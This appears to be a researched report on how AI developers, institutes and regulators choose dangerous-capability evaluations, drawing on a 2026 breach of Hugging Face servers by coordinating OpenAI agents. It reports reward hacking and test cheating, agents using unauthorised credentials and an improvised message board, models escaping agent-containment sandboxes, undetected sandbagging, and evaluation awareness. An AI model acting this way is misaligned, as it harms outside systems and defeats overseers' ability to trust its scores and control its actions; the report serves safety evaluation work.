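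An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose evaluations OpenAI had published, accounted for roughly 5%.

### Earlier evidence of the capability

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, two days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In the card, OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as High, one level below Critical, the highest in its framework. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

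OpenAI used a fairly broad set of evaluations. Two of its own tests related to the High level, one to Critical, and three provided background. AISI and the security company Irregular ran further tests. OpenAI's Critical test, VulnLMP, gives a model days to look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. GPT-5.6 Sol found real flaws and made progress towards exploiting them, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model was below Critical.

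The breach does not by itself prove this wrong. A different model did most of the work, many agents cooperated, and Hugging Face's systems may have been easier to attack than the software in VulnLMP. OpenAI had also acknowledged the general problem when it announced the model, writing that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

Several results pointed to abilities that the agents later used. On the AISI range, GPT-5.6 Sol had moved through a weakly protected network. It solved only 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in Irregular's hardest new benchmark, but its successes included finding serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A single flaw of that kind could be enough for an attack, so someone who treated success on any one test as a warning would have been more worried than someone who averaged the results.

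The published cyber tests apparently did not measure what a large group of agents could do by sharing discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and each agent has a 5% chance of working out any one of them. An agent working alone completes all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14%. If they share what they find, only one agent has to solve each step, so success is practically certain. These numbers are invented, and real chances would not be independent, but a test that runs one agent ten times would almost certainly miss this danger.

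### Earlier evidence of the propensity

The ability to break into a company is different from a propensity, or tendency, to do so without being asked. Evidence of a related propensity came from a test meant to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) reported on June 26 that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden information about the answers.

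The cheating also made the capability measurement unreliable. Counting cheats as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a sound estimate.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this, the company would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity the next day. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. An internal team had noticed similar activity in late May. OpenAI detected the behaviour but didn't recognise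 its importance. METR had cautioned that outsiders cannot check a company's monitoring without deep access to its internal systems.

To predict how a model will behave in use, OpenAI takes records of real work by an earlier model, has the new model continue from a point partway through, and grades the result automatically. In simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as using credentials the user had not authorised, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff then used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. This is a rare case in which later observation agreed with a change in behaviour predicted by an evaluation.

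The same method has been checked on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These estimates were impressively close, though some errors were larger for rare behaviours. But the records came from everyday conversations and coding, so the method could not show what hundreds of agents would do when stuck on a cyber benchmark.

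Earlier evidence from academic studies was weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only two studies of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend). Both found evidence of a real tendency, but the review rated the tendency only "weakly plausible" because the behaviour was uncommon and nobody had confirmed that it arose under natural conditions. OpenAI now describes reward hacking as a primary cause of the breach.

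After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, so testing under those conditions could have missed the problem. For example, if the rate were 5% in the original set-up, a hundred runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one compromise. A hundredfold drop, to 0.05%, would reduce that chance to 5%.

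### Hindsight and missing cases

After an incident, it is easy to find an earlier test that seems to have predicted it. Judging METR's finding as a warning also requires knowing how often models cheat on tests and never cause a serious incident. If half of all harmless models showed a similar warning sign, there would be a 50% chance of finding one before any given incident, even if the sign had no predictive value. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, so a warning based on such misbehaviour would be of little help in predicting which model will cause the next serious incident.

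Hindsight also affects claims about what would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so the claim may overstate how well the monitors would detect a new kind of incident.

Companies also control much of the evidence. METR and Redwood worked with about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, nearly all from one week, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The Hong trial is less open to selective reporting because the researchers registered it in advance. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI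 developers, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

Published studies may lean towards striking results. The review of loss-of-control research covers 19 studies, selected partly for their influence, and notes that studies that find nothing attract less attention. Incident records have a similar bias because they omit models that could have caused harm but never had the opportunity.

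### Whether the cases favour few or many evaluations

Nobody had fixed a curated set and a broad ensemble before these outcomes, so any comparison between them is a reconstruction.

| Outcome | What a few vetted tests would have suggested | What many varied tests would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Novices in the laboratory | Substantial help, going by VCT | Substantial help, since nearly all the biology benchmarks had high scores |
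| Cyber skill of the next models | Little, because two ranges cannot give a trend | Steady doubling, which was too slow |
| Ability to break into Hugging Face | Below Critical, going by VulnLMP | Mostly below Critical, with a few alarming successes |
| Propensity to do so | A warning, if the set included METR's test or OpenAI's simulation | The same warning, unless capability scores outweighed it |

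None of the four cases supports running many evaluations for its own sake. In biology, all three common benchmarks used written questions. Ten more of the same kind would have strengthened an impression that the trial did not confirm, and would have been less informative than one hands-on test. In cybersecurity, AISI learned more about the strongest models from a few long, difficult exercises than it could have from many short ones.

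The breach gives some support for using varied evaluations. Capability and propensity tests each provided part of the warning, and a curator interested only in hacking skill could have left out the evidence of cheating. But a set of five evaluations could include both kinds, as well as a test of many agents working together, which would have been more relevant than a seventh test of one agent's skill.

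ExploitGym also provides a reason for vetting besides accuracy. Before the breach, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have no known solution. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Evaluators who keep unsolved tasks in a test should check which ones are possible, give the model an acceptable way to stop, and isolate the test well enough to contain a model that keeps trying.

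## How developers, institutes and regulators choose evaluations

AI developers have to rate each new model before releasing it, without waiting for trials and incidents to reveal which tests predict danger. They usually explain the rating in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to show how the company chose its tests and what it concluded from them.

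### Ten biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. For Astra, the company used four tests for each threshold. It also reported final results for two tests it was retiring.

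The four High tests all concern laboratory know-how, especially working out why a procedure has failed. OpenAI chose this skill because it believes a lack of hands-on knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices. The threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score on three of the tests and a consensus expert score on the fourth.

Astra refused some questions, and OpenAI counted these refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on the model's ability. The last column of the table shows approximate scores with the refused questions left out.

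| Test | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% | 86% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% | 57% |

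Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. How refusals are treated affects the result only for the tacit knowledge test, where the raw score is below the threshold.

OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave one test above its threshold and one below, so the rating would depend on whether a single positive result is enough. The company also considered expert red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies, and says further laboratory studies could change the rating.

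Specialists wrote the questions in this curated set, and OpenAI compared the model with experts. But all four tests use written questions about the same obstacle. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with high scores on VCT and on a multiple-choice version of the published-protocol test did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. If written troubleshooting is a poor guide to practical help, all four tests are wrong in the same way.

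SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT, added more varied tests, and their results conflicted. Astra got the highest score yet on VCT, but did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on another biology test. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That version also gave the first response to earn full credit on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though experts were unsure whether its approach would work in practice. OpenAI reported these results alongside its own without combining them into a single score. A combined score could have hidden the full-credit response.

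### Uncertain thresholds for Critical

In the four Critical tests, a model predicts the results of biological experiments. Three are new and use unpublished data, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. The table gives the better score where OpenAI reports one for both Astra and a version without refusal training.

| Prediction task | Measure | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 |
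| How mutations affect a human protein | Share of variance predicted | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

No score reached its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical. This conclusion depends heavily on where OpenAI set the thresholds. OpenAI calls them preliminary and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set those for the three new tests. On the gene-therapy test, a simple baseline scores 0.29, which puts Astra about three quarters of the way from the baseline to the threshold. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

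The model would also have scored low on all four tests if it had held back on all of them. In separate experiments, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to do so. This doesn't show that Astra held back on these four tests, but the low scores are not independent reassurances.

OpenAI retired two earlier tests because of faults in what they measured. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins binds to a target. In transcripts, some earlier versions of the model guessed from a variable name containing "single_true" that there was only one right answer. The other test scored DNA designs with a prediction program instead of laboratory measurements, so a model could have improved its score by imitating the program's mistakes. Replacing such tests should make the set more valid, but it interrupts the record of how models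 have improved. OpenAI limited this problem by running GPT-5.6 Sol on new tests as well.

### The decision that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI then rated the model Critical in its September system card.

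OpenAI used six automated benchmarks, four public and two internal. Its experts also supervised attacks on real software, and the security company Irregular ran three more sets of tests. By then OpenAI had retired VulnLMP, which had been its only Critical test for GPT-5.6 less than two months earlier.

The automated results all suggested a large improvement, but some were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of whether models can break into the kinds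 of software that help contain AI agents, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

OpenAI does not say how much weight each result had, but the expert-led assessments were probably decisive. The Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-protected real systems without human help, and these assessments tested almost exactly that. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, and the supervising experts could not give it ideas. It produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

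Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware gave less alarming results in one respect. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI in effect gave more weight to the successes in its own assessments than to these failures. That seems right, because a success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led assessments describe only a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI made a judgement, though a cautious one, in generalising from two systems to many.

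The company therefore relied on different kinds of evidence in the two fields. In cybersecurity, it probably based its conclusion on a few long and expensive tests, while the benchmarks confirmed that Astra had improved in several ways. In biology, comparable tests would require people to do weeks of laboratory work, and the company relied much more on written questions.

### Anthropic's comparisons between models

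Anthropic has sometimes rated a new model by comparing it with a previously assessed one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model is below the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

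This method avoids having to decide what score is dangerous, but any mistake in the assessment of the older model carries over to the new one. The number of tests also affects how to interpret the comparison. Suppose a new model is weaker than the old one, but chance gives it a higher score on any one test 16% of the time. It would score lower on all of three independent tests 59% of the time, but on all of twenty only 3% of the time. Lower scores on all of twenty varied tests are therefore strong evidence that the new model is weaker, while three tests could easily miss an unusual skill. But a developer who required lower scores on all twenty would rarely get them, even for a weaker model.

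The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy also puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of an unofficial summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low required judgement. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that consider its models' capabilities together with its safeguards. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single test captures, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has broken its own rule.

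Anthropic, for example, had conflicting evidence about evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company as reporting an improvement over Opus 4.5 on a measure of how often the model expresses awareness of being tested. Other analysis, from inside and outside the company, suggested that the model could often tell it was being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic doubted the apparent improvement because of this second kind of evidence, without which it could not have recognised the problem.

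### What regulators and institutes ask for

Regulators have generally required companies to assess risks without telling them which tests to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds this gap in the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul. The California law defines catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Companies still have to choose evaluations that would help them assess that risk.

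The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about quality. It calls for evaluations that have internal and external validity and that others can reproduce. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. It also calls for open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour instead of following a fixed list of tasks. But it doesn't set a minimum number of evaluations. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what qualifies.

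Under these rules, neither a curated set nor a broad ensemble is enough without open-ended testing, since either could miss an ability that nobody thought to test.

Government institutes have partly relied on the same public tests as companies. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, the British and American institutes used LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Shared benchmarks make results easier to compare, but any faults in them will also affect the institutes' results. The UK institute also gets a different kind of evidence from its cyber ranges. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues welcomed such exercises because they are closer to real attacks.

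### Arguments for a few tests and for several

The case for a few high-effort tests is strongest when many threats share a stage. An AI system that escaped human control would probably have to copy itself to other computers, obtain money or computing power, and avoid shutdown. Testers could spend months finding out whether a model can do these things, giving it extra training and better tools to bring out its full ability. If the model still clearly failed, that would be evidence against many scenarios at once, which a large number of careless tests would not provide. The expense is easy to justify if the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

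But such a test would miss a model that could do little except help a person design a pathogen. The test also needs people to simulate the outside world and judge whether the model has succeeded, so its results depend partly on who runs it.

In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy also favoured demanding, specific tests. It preferred tests of cyberattack skills to tests of general coding, and preferred tests of the hardest steps in an attack to both. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, so that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. Such tests would be more relevant, but each would cost more and cover less.

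Gekker, Segal and colleagues argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that one excellent evaluation rarely supports a meaningful conclusion, and that many poor ones usually don't either. They propose starting with the decision the evaluations have to inform, then working out the threats, the abilities each threat requires, and the level at which those abilities become dangerous.

Their main example is an official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and know the site, so tests of programming and gathering information from outside would add little. The official should focus on whether the system can write code that moves through the network undetected and causes damage. A possible threshold is success in 10% of attempts.

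Within the chosen ability, Gekker and colleagues want more variety, with tests covering different types of flaw, programming languages and levels of difficulty. Some tests would overlap so that evaluators could recognise a lucky or unlucky result. They also warn against collecting tests by their label, since one well-known cybersecurity competition includes a maze puzzle that mostly tests general computer science. The researchers offer this combination of a narrow choice of abilities and several tests of each as practical advice, and say that it still needs experimental validation.

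Jackson and colleagues argue for variety in risk models, which estimate how likely and how large a harm would be, rather than in evaluations of AI systems. Their case is based on a workshop with 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field would need several risk models, partly because different decisions need different ones. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a limit requires a clear estimate near that limit, while choosing between safeguards requires a detailed account of how each would interrupt an attack.

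The other reason was uncertainty about which assumptions are right. Jackson and colleagues draw an analogy with climate science and epidemiology, where researchers combine forecasts from several models. They mention Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the most skilful. That method needs past outcomes, and they acknowledge that catastrophic AI risk has almost none. For now, the analogy supports comparing several risk models more than calculating weights for them.

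The report also argues that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Agreement is less reassuring if the models use the same benchmark scores or the same experts' judgments. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same safeguard would do more good than another. This would help someone choose between safeguards, but not decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release.

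The workshop's participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should be tailored to particular risk scenarios. Only a few evaluations could meet that standard for a group of risk models, so the workshop should not be read as an endorsement of broad ensembles.

### From two cyber benchmarks to an estimate of risk

Barrett and colleagues used very few evaluations in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study's main indicators were two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests AI agents on real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Barrett and colleagues divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Human experts and language models acting as experts then estimated how a given benchmark result would affect the number of attackers, how often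 each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

A third benchmark would help most if it concerned a step that the first two say little about. Suppose an attack requires a deceptive email, working malware and movement through a network, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

ln P = ln P(email) + ln P(malware) + ln P(network)

If the errors in the three logarithms are independent, their variances add up. Suppose experts can use the existing benchmarks to estimate the logarithms for malware and networks fairly well, with a variance of 0.1 for each, but the one for deceptive emails poorly, with a variance of 0.5. The table compares two possible additions. The new network benchmark is as accurate as the old one, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

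| Indicators | Total variance | 90% range around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two existing benchmarks | 0.70 | Within a factor of 4.0 |
| With another network benchmark | 0.68 | Within a factor of 3.9 |
| With an email trial that reduces that variance to 0.1 | 0.30 | Within a factor of 2.5 |

The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that evaluators should look for the least certain step before adding a benchmark. Even a fairly rough trial of deceptive emails could improve this forecast considerably, whereas another good test of network attacks would add little.

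The errors may not be independent, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's skills tend to improve together, so assuming independence is rarely justified. If the errors in the example had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the range with two benchmarks would widen from a factor of 4.0 to a factor of 6.3. Estimating such correlations quickly becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from 10 with five uncertain quantities to 45 with ten.

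A third benchmark could also greatly increase the work for experts. If each expert had to consider every combination of the five performance levels across benchmarks, the ransomware scenario would require 250 estimates per expert with two benchmarks and 1,250 with three. Assigning each risk factor to the most relevant benchmark would keep the total at 50 per expert, however many benchmarks there were.

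A more urgent reason to add an indicator is that Cybench is saturated. Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware still leaves room for models to improve, as Astra solved only 38% of its challenges. Using it as an indicator would require experts to make new estimates of what each level of success means for an attacker.

### A broad screen before a few costly tests

Evaluators could run many cheap tests first and use the results to decide where to run the expensive ones. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study when this would work.

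Suppose a developer has to check 20 threat routes, and its model is dangerous on two of them. A quick test takes 10 hours per route and gives a false alarm on 20% of harmless routes. A slow test takes 1,000 hours per route and gives a false alarm on 5%. Both tests miss 10% of dangers, and the errors are independent. The looser screen in the table has a lower threshold, so it misses only 2% of dangers but gives a false alarm on half of the harmless routes.

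| Plan | Costly tests, on average | Total hours | Dangers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly tests on randomly chosen routes | 5.6 | 5,600 | 25% |
| Screen, then costly tests where it raises an alarm | 5.4 | 5,600 | 81% |
| Looser screen, then costly tests | 11.0 | 11,200 | 88% |
| Costly tests on every route | 20 | 20,000 | 90% |

For the same number of hours, the screen more than triples the share of dangers detected. It can't detect more than running the longer test on every route would, because a danger missed at either stage goes undetected. For severe risks, the looser screen may be worth the extra hours.

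Overlapping misses do less harm in a staged plan than in an alarm that any single test can trigger. If the screen and the costly test miss exactly the same dangers, the staged plan detects 90% of all dangers, as many as full testing would. If they miss different ones, the plan misses every danger that either test misses.

The plan depends on how well cheap tests predict the results of costly ones. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in tests of professional work and tool use, a correlation of about 0.88. If dangerous capabilities were equally predictable and scores were normally distributed, giving the costly tests to the top fifth of models on the cheap tests would catch about 89% of the models in the top tenth for the capability. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only about half. A general screen could therefore work well for skills that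 rise with overall ability but badly for unusual, specialized ones.

| Stage | Error it can introduce | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing threat routes | Nobody thinks of an important route | Developers with outside specialists |
| Cheap screen | Refusals or weak effort hide an ability | Developers, on each major version of a model |
| Setting the trigger | A company sets it too high, or changes it after seeing results | A regulator, before testing starts |
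| Costly tests | The tasks or participants differ too much from a real attack | Government institutes or specialist companies |
| Checks on routes that passed the screen | There are too few checks to find rare misses | A body independent of the developer |

Astra's biology results show one way a screen can fail. A screen that ignored refusals would have cleared the model on the tacit knowledge test. ExploitBench has the opposite problem. Strong models score 100% on it, so using it as a screen would send all of them on to costly tests and save nothing.

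Developers are the obvious choice to run the screen, since they can test a model during training and have versions without refusal training. But they also have a reason to prefer a high trigger, because costly tests can delay a release. An outside body could set the trigger in advance and run the costly test on a few randomly chosen routes that the screen did not flag. Without such checks, nobody would learn how many dangers the screen misses, because the costly tests would cover only the routes it flagged.
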